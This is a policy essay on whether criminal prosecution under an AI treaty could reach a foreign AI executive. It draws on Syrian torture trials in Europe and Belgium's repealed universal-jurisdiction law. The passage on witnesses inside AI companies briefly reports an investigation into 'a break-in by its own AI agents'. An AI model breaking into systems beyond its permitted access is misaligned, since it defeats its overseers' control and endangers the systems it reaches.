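Alaa M. had treated patients in Germany for five years when police arrested him in June 2020. He had earlier worked in military hospitals in Homs and Damascus. Prosecutors said that he killed a prisoner there by injection and set fire to a teenage boy's genitals. The Frankfurt court sat for 188 days and heard more than 50 witnesses, including former colleagues. Witnesses received threats during the trial, and the court let some testify anonymously, disguised with wigs and glasses. TRIAL International reported that the court convicted him on two counts of murder and eight of torture. He has appealed,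 as has Ammar A., who was tried in Stuttgart. That trial took only 42 days because it dealt with a few raids and arrests in one town.

The man sentenced in The Hague in June 2026 had run interrogations for the National Defence Force, a pro-Assad militia. He came to the Netherlands in 2021 and settled with his family in Druten. The police received a tip soon after he arrived and arrested him in December 2023. He told the court he had only been a civil servant. *Dutch court jails Assad accomplice for 26 years for torture* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reported that nine victims testified about three detention centres where he worked in 2013 and 2014. The judges convicted him of 19 offences against eight of them and acquitted him over the ninth because they could not be sure he was the man who had interrogated her. Both sides could still appeal.

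The other defendant tried in the Netherlands, Mustafa A., belonged to the Liwa al-Quds militia. A Syrian human rights group gave his name to the Dutch war crimes unit in 2020. The appeal court convicted him over the arrest and torture of one civilian and ordered him to pay the man 40,000 euros. According to TRIAL International, this was the first time a court had awarded compensation under Syrian law in a case about international crimes.

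General Khaled al-Halabi ran an intelligence branch in Raqqa until rebels captured the city in 2013. France did not grant him asylum, and in 2015 he moved to Austria. Journalists later reported that Austria's domestic intelligence agency had helped him move and get asylum there, as a favour to the Israeli intelligence service, Mossad. In 2023 an Austrian court acquitted four senior intelligence officials of abusing their powers in the affair.

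Austrian prosecutors began investigating al-Halabi in 2016, after the Commission for International Justice and Accountability sent them evidence, but he was not in custody until December 2024. Musab Abu Rukbah, a police officer from the same city, became a suspect because one of his alleged victims recognised him in a refugee camp. The two men went on trial together. More than a dozen witnesses described beatings, electric shocks and dousing with hot and cold water, according to B.T.'s *Østrigsk domstol dømmer tidligere syrisk efterretningschef for tortur* (2026). Al-Halabi said he had not known about any violence in his building, but the presiding judge told him that of course he had known.

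The Vienna trial lasted only about a month, probably in part because the charges did not include crimes against humanity, which would have required prosecutors to prove a wider attack on civilians. Austria added crimes against humanity to its criminal code only in 2015, too late for acts in 2011 to 2013. The ordinary offences charged instead were easier to prove but carried lower sentences.

### Trials without the accused

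The most senior Syrian officials convicted in Europe were tried in their absence. Ali Mamlouk had directed the National Security Bureau, which oversaw Syria's intelligence services. Jamil Hassan had led Air Force Intelligence, and Abdel Salam Mahmoud had run its investigations at Mezzeh airport in Damascus. In November 2013 Air Force Intelligence arrested Patrick Dabbagh, a student, and his father Mazen, who worked at the French school in Damascus. Both had French and Syrian citizenship, and both died in custody. In May 2024 a Paris court tried the three officials in four days, with no defence lawyers present, and sentenced them to life in prison.

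France could hold this trial because the victims were French citizens. Its rules on universal jurisdiction would not have allowed the trial, since none of the three officials had come to France. Those rules do allow France to try a suspect who was in the country when the case opened and later fled. In 1999 French police arrested Ely Ould Dah, a Mauritanian officer on a training course in Montpellier, for torturing Mauritanian prisoners. He fled the following year after a court released him under supervision. In 2005 a court in Nîmes, relying on the torture convention, convicted him in his absence and sentenced him to ten years in prison.

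A trial in absentia leaves an official judgment and can keep an arrest warrant in force, which makes foreign travel risky for the people convicted. It tests the evidence poorly, because nobody cross-examines witnesses on the defendant's behalf. For that reason, European human rights law generally requires a new trial for anyone convicted in absentia who did not give up the right to attend. Germany does not hold such trials for serious crimes, so although German judges issued a warrant for Jamil Hassan in 2018, a German court could try him only if police arrested him.

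### Acquittals and an escape

In June 2024 a Stockholm court acquitted Mohammed Hamo, a former brigadier general, of aiding war crimes. Prosecutors argued that he had helped to arm a division of the Syrian army that took part in indiscriminate attacks around Hama and Homs in 2012. The judges accepted that the army had attacked indiscriminately, but ruled that prosecutors had not proved that Hamo's work contributed to the attacks. Survivors could often identify the defendant in the torture cases, but Hamo had worked away from the fighting. Such cases need documents or testimony from colleagues to show what the officer's work led to.

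The case against Adib Mayaleh, the former central bank governor, has run into a similar difficulty. The Court of Cassation rejected his claim to immunity, but the investigating judges had already dropped the charges against him in May 2024 for lack of evidence, and an appeal court confirmed their decision in January 2025. He is now an "assisted witness", a French legal status between witness and accused.

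Courts have also acquitted members of groups that fought against Assad. In September 2025 a court in Düsseldorf found too little evidence to convict two Islamic State members of war crimes. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of a rebel commander who had posed with an enemy's corpse, ruling that his behaviour was disrespectful but not serious enough to be a war crime. All three still received prison sentences for belonging to a terrorist organisation.

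An Austrian court convicted Abu Rukbah, but he left the country after the verdict. An Austrian appeal court had released him from custody in January 2025 under less restrictive conditions. In August 2026 Syrian security forces arrested him in the southern province of Daraa, as *Syria arrests Assad-era officer convicted in Austria* (2026) reported. Whether he will serve the Austrian sentence now depends on the new Syrian government, which may prefer to try him itself.

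### The number of cases

The Syrian trials are among a still small number of universal jurisdiction cases. TRIAL International counted 34 new cases and 23 convictions worldwide for 2025, including convictions on appeal. Three of those convictions were of men from Assad's side (Alaa M., Ammar A. and Mustafa A.). Most of the other Syrian cases concerned Islamic State or rebel groups.

TRIAL International's online announcement of the *Universal Jurisdiction Annual Review* (2026) gives a total of 86 cases in 20 countries, while FIDH, which also publishes the review, gives 91. The better figure is 86 because it matches the number of cases described in the review. It excludes many investigations with no public developments during the year. Including those, more than 160 matters were under investigation or before the courts.

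Most of the figures fell in 2025, despite the announcements that they are rising every year. FIDH's *Universal jurisdiction annual review* (2025) reports fewer new cases and convictions than in 2024, and notes that the previous edition covered 95 cases. Only the number of prosecuting countries rose. The totals also include cases based on the nationality of the suspect or victim, so fewer depend on universal jurisdiction alone.

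### What the trials achieved

The Koblenz judgments were the first anywhere to find, after a full trial, that Assad's officials had committed crimes against humanity. Prosecutors could also reuse the evidence. In December 2025 German prosecutors charged Fahad A., an alleged guard at Branch 251, with taking part in more than 100 violent interrogations. The agencies that cooperated on the earlier cases have since taken on larger ones. In July 2024 police in Germany and Sweden arrested eight suspected members of a militia and an intelligence service that had controlled Yarmouk, a besieged district of Damascus. The trial of five of them, which opened in Koblenz in November 2025, is the first anywhere for the war crime of starving civilians.

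Most of those who stood trial in person held middle or low rank. Al-Halabi was a general, but he ran only one branch in a provincial city. TRIAL International acknowledges that universal jurisdiction has "only rarely succeeded" against the most powerful people. Senior officials had less reason to seek asylum in Europe while Assad was in power, and Assad remains in Russia despite the French warrants.

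The verdicts also came late, Raslan's about ten years after his crimes and the one in The Hague about twelve. Assad's prisons continued to operate after the Koblenz judgments, until rebels overthrew him. The trials may have discouraged some officers, but there is no good evidence that they did. The Syrian cases therefore offer little evidence for the deterrent effect that an AI treaty would rely on. They are not a close test, though, because Assad's officers were defending a government on which their own safety depended, and so had less freedom to stop than a company executive has.

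Syrian courts have begun to try the leaders themselves. On 11 August 2026 a Damascus court sentenced eight people to death. Only Atef Najib, a former security chief in Daraa, was in court. The other seven were convicted in absentia and cannot appeal. They include Assad, his brother Maher and a former defence minister. *A Verdict with No Public Record* (Abdulghany, 2026) criticised the court for announcing its conclusions without publishing a reasoned judgment.

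The death sentences make it harder for other countries to help. European states do not extradite people who may be executed, and the UN evidence body cannot give its material to a court that can impose the death penalty. Suspects in Europe will therefore probably still be tried there, even though Syria's government now wants to prosecute them.

### The conditions behind the convictions

Universal jurisdiction depends heavily on catching suspects, as the war in Ukraine shows. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, many European states opened structural investigations, with more political support and better cooperation than the early Syrian inquiries had. Yet most suspects were out of reach, and TRIAL International found concrete results from universal jurisdiction only in Finland, which convicted a Russian for war crimes committed in 2014, and Lithuania, which obtained a Russian serviceman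 from Ukraine.

Compared with Ukraine and with the failed cases, the successful Syrian prosecutions had most of these conditions in common:

- The suspects lived in the prosecuting country. Many had come as refugees and could not safely go home.
- Survivors and former colleagues also lived in Europe and were willing to testify, sometimes despite threats.
- The Syrian state had kept detailed records of its crimes, and people inside Syria took great risks to get them out.
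- Investigators began years before the arrests and stored evidence that they could use against several defendants.
- The offence was already in national law when the defendant committed it, and the courts had clear jurisdiction.
- Specialised police and prosecutors had the time and money for cases that could take five years or more.
- Asylum offices, human rights groups, the UN evidence body and foreign prosecutors shared what they knew.
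- The defendants had no immunity that the courts would recognise.
- Everyone agreed that the acts were crimes. The defendants denied taking part in torture or knowing about it, and did not claim that it was lawful.
- The prosecuting governments had little to lose. They had already broken with Assad, who had few means of retaliating against them.

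## Arresting and convicting an AI developer

The Syrian defendants had settled in Europe and could not safely go home, so police could spend years preparing a case before arresting them. The American executive in the example is only visiting Paris, so police would have a few days. French prosecutors would need to have most of their evidence ready, hear about the trip in time, and persuade a judge not to release the executive, who could otherwise flee. Ely Ould Dah, the Mauritanian officer convicted in his absence in Nîmes, had fled France while under court supervision.

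### Executives who visit and executives who stay away

French police have arrested a technology executive on arrival before. In August 2024 they took Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging app Telegram, into custody as he left his plane at Le Bourget, near Paris, according to *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (Noude, 2026). Telegram had ignored official requests from French investigators while users shared child sexual abuse images on the app. A judge released Durov on bail of 5 million euros but did not let him leave France until March 2025.

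The same cybercrime unit has had less success with Elon Musk. It began investigating his platform X in January 2025 and later widened the investigation to include suspected complicity in spreading child sexual abuse images and sexual deepfakes made with Grok, the chatbot of Musk's AI company xAI. Investigators summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews in Paris on 20 April 2026, as Petrequin (2026) reported in *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk over X’s alleged “complicity” in spreading child abuse materials*. Neither attended. Musk calls the investigation politically motivated, and X denies wrongdoing. In May prosecutors asked investigating judges to place both under formal investigation. If they ignored a new summons, the judges could issue a warrant that would have the same effect as placing them under formal investigation, according to Reuters'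 *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026).

Uren (2026), in *Musk Snubs French Authorities*, saw no real chance that Musk would have been arrested as Durov was, because Durov is a French citizen and Musk has the American government's support. Uren would still advise Musk to stay away from Paris. France can at least investigate Musk in his absence, since X operates there. It could not investigate the executive in the example case that way, because the executive's only link to France is the visit.

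In January 2017 American agents arrested Oliver Schmidt, a German manager at Volkswagen, over the company's emissions scandal. They caught him at Miami airport on his way home from a holiday, and a court later sentenced him to seven years in prison. American prosecutors charged Volkswagen's former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, in 2018, but he stayed in Germany, which does not extradite its citizens to the United States, and he never stood trial in America. The first arrest under an AI treaty might also succeed by surprise, but other executives would probably then stop visiting countries that had joined the treaty.

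### AI staff in Europe

Many people who build advanced models live in Europe. Google DeepMind employs about 2,000 people in Britain, according to City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles*. The Decoder's *OpenAI opens London office with room for over 500 employees* reported that OpenAI has about 200 staff in London and has leased an office for more than 500. In February 2026, when OpenAI announced that London would become its largest research centre outside San Francisco, about 30 of its London staff were researchers, according to Tech.eu's *OpenAI to establish London as biggest research hub outside the US* (2026). OpenAI's European headquarters are in Dublin.

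Anthropic (2026) lists offices in London, Dublin, Paris, Zurich, Munich and Milan. Mobile World Live's *Anthropic unveils large London office expansion* (2026) reported that more than 200 of its employees work in London, including around 60 safety researchers, and that it plans space there for about 800. According to Anthropic, the Zurich office does research and opened under the AI scientist Neil Houlsby.

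The people who approve the largest training runs mostly live in the United States, and those who live elsewhere can move there. Google DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, ran the laboratory from London until the summer of 2026, when he stepped back to become its chair. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had moved to California within the previous year, now controls Gemini, Google's main AI model, according to *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (Constantin, 2026). A company that feared arrests could make the same change, though Google did not make it to avoid prosecution.

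A travel restriction would stop an executive from visiting European staff, customers and ministers. Anthropic's European customers include the insurer Generali, the energy company Enel and the tyre maker Pirelli, and it tripled its staff in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in a year (Anthropic 2025). But regional managers can look after customers, and the head of a company can join meetings by video. X still operates in France while its owner stays away. A restriction on one executive would therefore be a nuisance. The company would suffer much more if its senior researchers also had to avoid Britain, France and Switzerland, because it could hardly run its laboratories there without them.

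### When part of the run happens in a party state

A European laboratory could also give prosecutors ordinary territorial jurisdiction. French law treats a crime as committed in France if any of its constituent acts took place there, and English courts can usually try a crime if a substantial part of it happened in England. OpenAI has advertised a job in London, *Researcher, Training*, for someone to improve its flagship models and help with the infrastructure for training them. If Britain were a party, British prosecutors could argue that part of the offence took place in Britain if an engineer in that job helped to launch and repair the run in Texas, or if some of the chips were in Britain.

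Prosecutors in that position would not need universal jurisdiction. They could open the case before the executive travelled, issue a warrant and search the local office. The objection that the United States never joined the treaty would also be much weaker.

A company could avoid this by keeping its European staff and data centres out of any prohibited run. The project would lose some of the company's best researchers, but probably not much computing power. According to The Decoder, OpenAI paused its British data centre project because of energy costs and regulation, shortly before it took the larger London office.

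### Proving the size of the run

An expert witness could calculate the size of a training run in two ways. One is to multiply the number of chips by the time they ran and the speed they sustained. The other starts from the finished model. For the usual designs, the number of operations is roughly

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3×10^24 FLOP, close to the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. A model with 2 trillion parameters and 42 trillion tokens would need about 5×10^26, the size of the run in the example case. The result would not have to be precise, because the run was so far over the ceiling.

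The expert would need reliable numbers for these formulas. Satellite images can show the size of a data centre, its cooling equipment and its power lines. With their servers and cooling, 100,000 H100 chips draw roughly 150 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes use, and electricity records could show that they ran for months. That would prove that the company had enough computing power, since even 200 of those chips could pass the ceiling in under five months. But the company might have used the chips to answer customers' questions or to train many small models, each below the ceiling. Training tends to cause sharper swings in power use, though a court would want better proof.

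The best proof would be the training logs, the saved copies of the model, and the records of which job each chip was running, all of which the company holds in the United States. At first, the company might not hide them, because the run is legal in Texas and AI companies like to advertise the scale of their training. To sell the model in Europe, it would also have to notify the European Commission, because the EU's AI Act requires this once training passes 10^25 FLOP, ten times the treaty's ceiling. Defence lawyers would object that prosecutors may not use a statement the law forced the company to make. After one conviction, companies would probably publish much less.

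### Getting records out of a country that has not joined

The treaty's inspectors would make excellent witnesses in a state that had joined the treaty. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuing physical access to AI chips, and want new chips tracked from the factory. They would also prohibit clusters larger than 16 H100s outside monitored sites; a cluster of 16 would need about five years to reach the ceiling. But the inspectors could not enter a data centre in Texas. If Taiwan took part, its factories' sales records might show how many chips the American company bought, but not what it did with them.

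Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to help find hidden chips. A government can use secret intelligence to decide on sanctions, but in a criminal trial the defence has a right to challenge the evidence. An agency may let the case fail rather than reveal its source.

Prosecutors normally obtain records from abroad by asking the other government for legal assistance. Treaties usually let that government refuse if helping would harm its essential interests. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2026 that the US Justice Department had refused to help France investigate X. Petrequin reported that the department, in its letter, accused France of "wrongfully regulating through prosecution" the business of a social media platform. The Paris prosecutors said they had no knowledge of the letter, according to CP24 (2026). If the Journal was right, the department refused even though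 the investigation partly concerned child sexual abuse images, which are illegal in both countries. It would be even less likely to help investigate a training run that broke no American law.

French investigators could search the company's offices in France without American help. Gendarmes searched X's Paris premises in February 2026, and investigators called X employees as witnesses. An AI company's Paris staff might have messages from the executive on their laptops, or access to internal systems. The company could cut off that access as soon as it heard of the arrest, so investigators would have to carry out the search at the same time.

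### Witnesses inside the company

Survivors and former colleagues testified in the Syrian trials, and several survivors travelled to the Netherlands for the 2026 trial in The Hague, according to the Syrian human rights group SCM's statement *The Hague Court Convicts “Rafik A.” of Crimes Against Humanity* (2026). An AI development offence would have no victims to testify, and only the company's staff would have direct knowledge of the training run.

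Speaking to outsiders can be risky for an AI developer's employees. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, an independent evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate a break-in by its own AI agents. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above its short-term interests. Their letter to the company's oversight groups says he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. The researchers also feared that the way OpenAI had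 communicated the dismissals would discourage others from disagreeing openly, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI has not given enough detail for an outsider to judge who is right. Even by its own account, three people lost their jobs over how they handled information, and an engineer who sent training logs to a French prosecutor would be going much further. American law protects people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to American officials to report a suspected crime, but this protection does not cover disclosures to foreign officials. American prosecutors could treat such a disclosure as economic espionage, which carries up to 15 years in prison.

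A witness might therefore have to leave the United States for good, as the Syrian photographer code-named Caesar had to leave Syria. The treaty could provide witnesses with residence, money for lawyers and protection from extradition. It would also need to guarantee leniency for engineers who had worked on the training run, because anyone who had substantially helped with it would be confessing to a crime by testifying.

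### Proving what the executive knew

The prosecution would also have to prove that the executive knew roughly how large the run was. This should be the easier part if investigators can get the company's documents. A run of 5×10^26 FLOP costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so there would be a budget, a presentation to the board and probably messages about the number of chips.

Proving who gave the order would be harder. The Hague court acquitted the Syrian interrogator over one alleged victim for lack of proof of identity, according to the District Court of The Hague's *Interrogator for Syrian Assad regime sentenced to 26 years’ imprisonment* (2026). Large companies often approve spending in stages, through committees. The executive might say that the board approved a computing budget and that the technical staff later decided how much of it to spend on one model. A junior employee, such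 as an engineer who prepared training data, could more plausibly say they never knew how large the run would be.

### Seven hours and twelve years

Suppose each of the 100,000 chips sustains 4×10^14 operations a second. That is about 40 per cent of an H100's top speed, close to what Meta reported for its Llama 3 model in 2024. Together the chips perform 4×10^19 operations a second, and the run would proceed like this:

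| Stage | Operations completed | Time since the start |
|---|---|---|
| Approval and monitoring required under MIRI's draft | 10^22 | 4 minutes |
| Treaty's ceiling | 10^24 | 7 hours |
| Notification required under the EU's AI Act | 10^25 | 3 days |
| End of the run | 5×10^26 | 145 days |

The offence would be complete before the end of the first working day. If another government asked for an explanation and received one within the five days MIRI's draft allows, the run would already be 17 times over the ceiling.

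The Dutch verdict of June 2026 came about twelve years after the Syrian interrogator's crimes, though much of that time passed before he reached the Netherlands. It came two and a half years after his arrest, and the case is now on appeal, according to TRIAL International's *Name withheld*. An AI case might skip the early years, since the training run and the head of the company would probably be well known. But a developer could still complete six runs of this size, one after another, in two and a half years, and French courts can be much slower.

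An arrest during the run would not stop it either. If the treaty made it a crime to order or attempt a prohibited run, French police could arrest the executive in France before the run crossed the ceiling. But the computers in Texas would keep working, and a deputy could take over. The company might agree to halt the run to get its leader released, but a French court could not force it to. Police could physically stop a run only by seizing enough of the chips, which would have to be in a country that had joined the treaty.

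### Whether the threat of prison would deter

Supporters of criminal penalties could reply that the penalties are meant to deter people before a training run begins, and that only a few people need to be deterred. Scher and colleagues think that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research they would restrict. Far fewer could approve a run of this cost. Those people plan months ahead and have lawyers to advise them, so the threat of punishment should deter them more than it deters most offenders.

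Research on international prosecutions gives this some support. Hunjoon Kim and Kathryn Sikkink studied 100 countries in political transition and concluded in 2010 that human rights trials reduced repression, both where they were held and in other countries. In 2016 Hyeran Jo and Beth Simmons found that the ICC could deter some governments, as well as rebel groups that wanted to appear legitimate. Cause and effect are hard to establish in such studies, because a government that tries its torturers or joins the ICC may already have decided to behave better. Both studies also concern violence by officials and rebels, and neither tested what happens when a foreign court threatens a business executive whose own government approves of the conduct.

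Price-fixing is a closer comparison. American antitrust officials have described international cartels that operated in Europe and Asia but left out the United States because their members feared prison there. The officials had an interest in saying their penalties worked, but the story is plausible, and it involves business people changing their plans because of a foreign criminal law. The cartels still fixed prices elsewhere. Similarly, an AI executive could escape punishment by staying out of Europe and still carry out the training run.

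Criminologists generally find that the chance of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. An American executive who stayed at home would have almost no chance of being caught. The people who lead AI companies may also be unusually hard to deter. Scher and colleagues cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as putting the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong at 10 to 25 per cent, and note that Musk has indicated he joined the race because it would happen without him. Someone who carries on despite such beliefs would probably not stop just to remain free to travel to countries such as France. A treaty that also restrained their competitors might change their minds, but one without the United States would leave their American competitors free to continue.

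The threat might affect the engineers more. They would gain less from the run than the head of the company, and many of them have family in Europe or hope to work there one day. Nationals of party states could also face prosecution at home. Some would refuse to work on a prohibited run or ask to move to another project. A large American company could probably still find enough people, but it would have to choose from a smaller group and pay them more.

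## Belgium's law of 1993 and its repeal in 2003

Even with the executive in custody and the evidence ready, a French trial would need a government willing to face American anger for years. Belgium faced a similar choice over its own universal jurisdiction law, the broadest in Europe from 1993 to 2003. Belgian courts completed one trial under the law, and parliament repealed it seven weeks after the US defence secretary threatened to withhold money for NATO's new headquarters in Brussels.

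### Who could bring a case

*Belgian War Crimes Law Undone by Its Global Reach* (Frankel, 2003) reports that parliament passed the law unanimously in June 1993 as an uncontroversial way of carrying out the Geneva Conventions. The law at first covered only war crimes, but parliament added genocide and crimes against humanity in February 1999. The 1999 act gave Belgian courts jurisdiction wherever the crime took place and allowed suspects to be prosecuted whatever their official position.

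The law did not require the suspect to be in Belgium. A Belgian judge could investigate a foreigner who had never visited the country, and the complainant did not have to be Belgian or live there (Smis and Van der Borght, 2003, *Belgian Law concerning The Punishment of Grave Breaches of International Humanitarian Law*).

Belgian procedure made the 1993 law much more powerful. As in France, people who say they are victims of a crime can take a complaint directly to an investigating judge, who must then investigate even if the prosecutor would prefer not to. A group of foreigners could therefore start a Belgian criminal investigation of another country's leader, and the Belgian government could not stop them.

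### The trial of four Rwandans

Nobody used the law until the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Soldiers in Kigali killed Claire Beckers, a Belgian woman, along with her Rwandan husband and their daughter. Claire's sister Martine went to the police in Brussels. Eric Gillet, a human rights lawyer, took up her case and those of about 30 Rwandans living in Belgium, some of whom had recognised their former tormentors in the street. According to Frankel, no magistrate seriously pursued the cases until early 1995, when Gillet and his colleagues publicly accused the authorities of acting as accomplices to genocide. Within weeks the justice ministry appointed a judge, who went to Rwanda with a team of police.

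The trial opened in Brussels in 2001. The defendants were two nuns, a former government minister and a university professor, none of whom had been involved in killing the Beckers family. The jury deliberated for 11 hours and convicted all four on most of the 55 counts. They received sentences of 12 to 20 years.

The defendants and many witnesses lived in the prosecuting country, as in the later Syrian cases. The government that the four defendants had supported lost power in 1994, so no state came to their defence.

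### Complaints against Sharon and the Americans

Later that June, Palestinians living in Lebanon filed a complaint against Ariel Sharon, the Israeli prime minister. He had been defence minister in 1982, when Christian militiamen killed hundreds of refugees in the Sabra and Shatila camps in Beirut. Other complaints named Saddam Hussein, Fidel Castro, Yasser Arafat, the Rwandan president Paul Kagame and oil companies working in Burma. One British man went to a Belgian embassy and demanded an investigation of the BBC, which he believed was trying to assassinate him. More than 40 complaints were filed, but few led to a real investigation, according to *Universal jurisdiction: lessons from the Belgian experience*, an account by a participant in the events.

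A Brussels appeal court at first limited the law, dismissing the complaint against Sharon in June 2002 because he was not in Belgium. The Court of Cassation, Belgium's highest criminal court, reversed that decision on 12 February 2003. It ruled that Sharon had immunity while he was prime minister, but that suspects did not have to be present in Belgium. The case against others, including the former general Amos Yaron, could therefore continue. Binyamin Netanyahu, then foreign minister, called the complaint a "blood libel", and Israel recalled its ambassador.

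The following month a group of Iraqis filed a complaint against former president George H. W. Bush, Dick Cheney, Colin Powell and the retired general Norman Schwarzkopf. It concerned an American missile attack on a Baghdad bunker in 1991 that killed at least 200 civilians. Powell, by then secretary of state, said the United States had warned Belgium that such laws made it hard for American officials to travel (Ratner, 2003, *Belgium's War Crimes Statute*).

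### The filters of April 2003

Louis Michel, the Belgian foreign minister, said that opportunists were abusing the law and that Belgium "must not impose itself as the moral conscience of the world". Parliament was already considering amendments and now hurried them through. The Liberals broke with their Socialist and Green coalition partners and passed the changes with Flemish conservatives and the far-right Vlaams Blok, as Statewatch's *Belgian law on war crimes lets Bush snr off and Sharon* (2003) reported.

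The new rules kept universal jurisdiction, but victims could no longer start cases that had no link to Belgium, and only the federal prosecutor could open them. The prosecutor could refuse if a complaint was clearly unfounded, described no crime under the law or could not lead to an admissible case. The prosecutor could also refuse if the case belonged before an international court or the courts of a state more closely connected to it, provided they were independent and fair. The complainant could appeal. The amendments also made the law respect immunity under international law, as the International Court of Justice had required in the Arrest Warrant case of 2002.

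Ministers received a separate power to send a case to the suspect's own country if that country punished the same crimes and guaranteed a fair trial. This resembles subsidiarity, the principle that a court with no link to the crime defers to a state with closer ties if that state is genuinely prosecuting. But the Belgian version was looser, since, as Smis and Van der Borght pointed out, nothing guaranteed that a court in the other country would ever hear the case.

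Ministers soon used the power. On 14 May, four days before a Belgian general election, another group of Iraqis filed a complaint against Tommy Franks, the American general who had commanded the invasion of Iraq. The government referred it to the United States. It later referred a complaint against President George W. Bush there too, and one against Tony Blair to Britain. By mid-July the Bush and Blair cases had been dropped, according to Davies (2003).

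### Rumsfeld's statement of 12 June

The American government was not satisfied. A bill introduced in the House of Representatives on 9 May would have banned American cooperation with universal jurisdiction cases. The bill, which never became law, would also have authorised the president to use "all necessary means" to help any American or ally imprisoned because of such a case.

Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, went further when he came to Brussels for a NATO meeting on 12 June. He called the lawsuits "absurd" and said Belgium had made its legal system a "platform for divisive, politicized lawsuits" against its allies, as Garamone (2003) reported for the US military's press service in *Rumsfeld calls Belgium suits 'absurd'*. He said that until the matter was settled, the United States would oppose any more spending on NATO's new headquarters, a project worth about 350 million dollars,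 and would consider whether its officials could keep coming to Brussels. NATO's secretary general, George Robertson, avoided saying that the alliance might leave Belgium, but told reporters there would be "profound implications" if ministers and commanders could not attend meetings, according to Dawn.

Rumsfeld said it was not for outsiders to tell Belgium what to do. The next day, the State Department's spokesman was more direct: "The goal is to get them to change the law" (*U.S. Reaction to Belgian Universal Jurisdiction Law*, 2003).

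Human Rights Watch replied that Rumsfeld should have read the amended law, which Belgium had already used to send the Franks case to the United States. That was true, but even with the law's filters, American officials still depended on a Belgian prosecutor or minister to dispose of each new complaint.

### The law of August 2003

The Belgian government announced on 22 June that it would amend the law again. A new coalition under the same prime minister, Guy Verhofstadt, took office in July and decided to repeal it altogether. Parliament finished voting on 1 August, and the replacement took effect six days later. Belgium's *Act of 5 August 2003 on serious violations of international humanitarian law* (2003) allows a prosecution for crimes abroad in three situations:

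- The suspect is Belgian or mainly lives in Belgium.
- The victim was Belgian when the crime took place, or had by then lived legally in Belgium for at least three years.
- A treaty or customary international law obliges Belgium to prosecute.

Victims could still go directly to an investigating judge if the suspect was Belgian or lived in Belgium. In the other two situations only the federal prosecutor could start a case, and nobody could appeal a refusal. Belgium's constitutional court struck down the ban on appeals in 2005. Since then the prosecutor has needed a court's approval to reject most complaints, but there is still no appeal if the prosecutor closes a case on the ground that another country's courts should hear it.

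The Act also dealt with Rumsfeld's complaint about travel. It bars Belgian authorities from arresting anyone during a visit made at the official invitation of Belgium or an international organisation based there. This protection covers only the visit and applies to guests from any country, whereas Frankel described it as automatic immunity for officials of NATO and EU countries.

Pending cases could continue only if investigators had already taken some step and either at least one complainant had been Belgian when the case began or at least one suspect lived in Belgium when the Act took effect. The cases about Rwanda continued, as did one about the murder of Belgian priests in Guatemala and the one against Hissène Habré that later led Belgium to sue Senegal. On 24 September the Court of Cassation dismissed the cases against the Americans and Israelis.

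### How far American pressure explains the repeal

In a joint statement, Human Rights Watch's *Belgium* (2003), six human rights groups blamed American pressure for the repeal. Verhofstadt denied this and said that pressure would, if anything, have had the opposite effect, according to DW's *Belgium to Amend Controversial War Crimes Law* (2003).

Belgian politicians had begun to reconsider the law more than a year before the first complaint against an American. Ratner cites a bill on the subject from December 2001. But not all the early proposals aimed at repeal. Human Rights Watch's *Q&A* (January 2003) described amendments that would have restored the law's original scope after the courts had narrowed it. The ruling of the International Court of Justice does not explain the repeal either, because it concerned immunity, which the April amendments had already dealt with.

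A complaint against Michel himself probably mattered more. A small Flemish nationalist party accused him of breaking the law by approving arms sales to Nepal, and DW reported that the government hurriedly prepared the new amendments soon afterwards. The main opposition party wanted similar changes. In July, the government said it had compared the laws of other Western countries and found that most required a clear link to the case. It also said it wanted a law that left no room for political judgment about individual cases. This was a fair criticism of the April filters, under which ministers had to decide which foreign leaders to spare.

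The timing still favours American pressure as the explanation. In Frankel's account, Verhofstadt promised to repeal the law after the complaints in May, before Rumsfeld spoke. But *U.S. Reaction to Belgian Universal Jurisdiction Law* cites a New York Times report of 14 June, with Michel as its source and a headline about Belgium resisting American pressure for repeal. Eight days later the government announced the new restrictions. Alain Destexhe, a senator who had supported the law, said Rumsfeld's remarks caused "a kind of vertigo" and suddenly made the law very unpopular. Israel's recall of its ambassador in February had no similar effect.

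Without the threat to NATO's headquarters, Belgium would probably have kept universal jurisdiction with some version of the April filters. The many complaints, including the one against Michel, had left the law with few defenders by the time Rumsfeld arrived. Many Belgians also thought he was punishing them for opposing the war in Iraq, though American officials denied it. If those Belgians were right, the law might have survived had Belgium taken a different position on Iraq.

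### What Belgian courts can still do

Belgium continues to try people who have settled there. In 2019 a Brussels jury convicted Fabien Neretse, a Rwandan, of genocide. Another Rwandan, Emmanuel Nkunduwimye, stood trial from April to June 2024 for genocide and war crimes including murder and rape, according to TRIAL International's *Summary of the trial of Mr EN* (2024). He received a 25-year prison sentence. In late September 2026 police arrested the former head of a Rwandan care home for disabled people on suspicion of taking part in the genocide, as *Rwanda genocide* (2026) reported. The first Belgian case about war crimes in Syria concerns an alleged militia commander who came to Belgium in 2015 to join his family, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Belgium Launches Syria Violations Probe, Detains War Crimes Suspect*.

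A suspect's Belgian nationality is also enough for jurisdiction. In October 2024 prosecutors began investigating a Belgian-Israeli soldier over possible war crimes in Gaza, as Dawn's *Belgium opens war crimes probe into soldier fighting for Israel in Gaza* (2024) reported.

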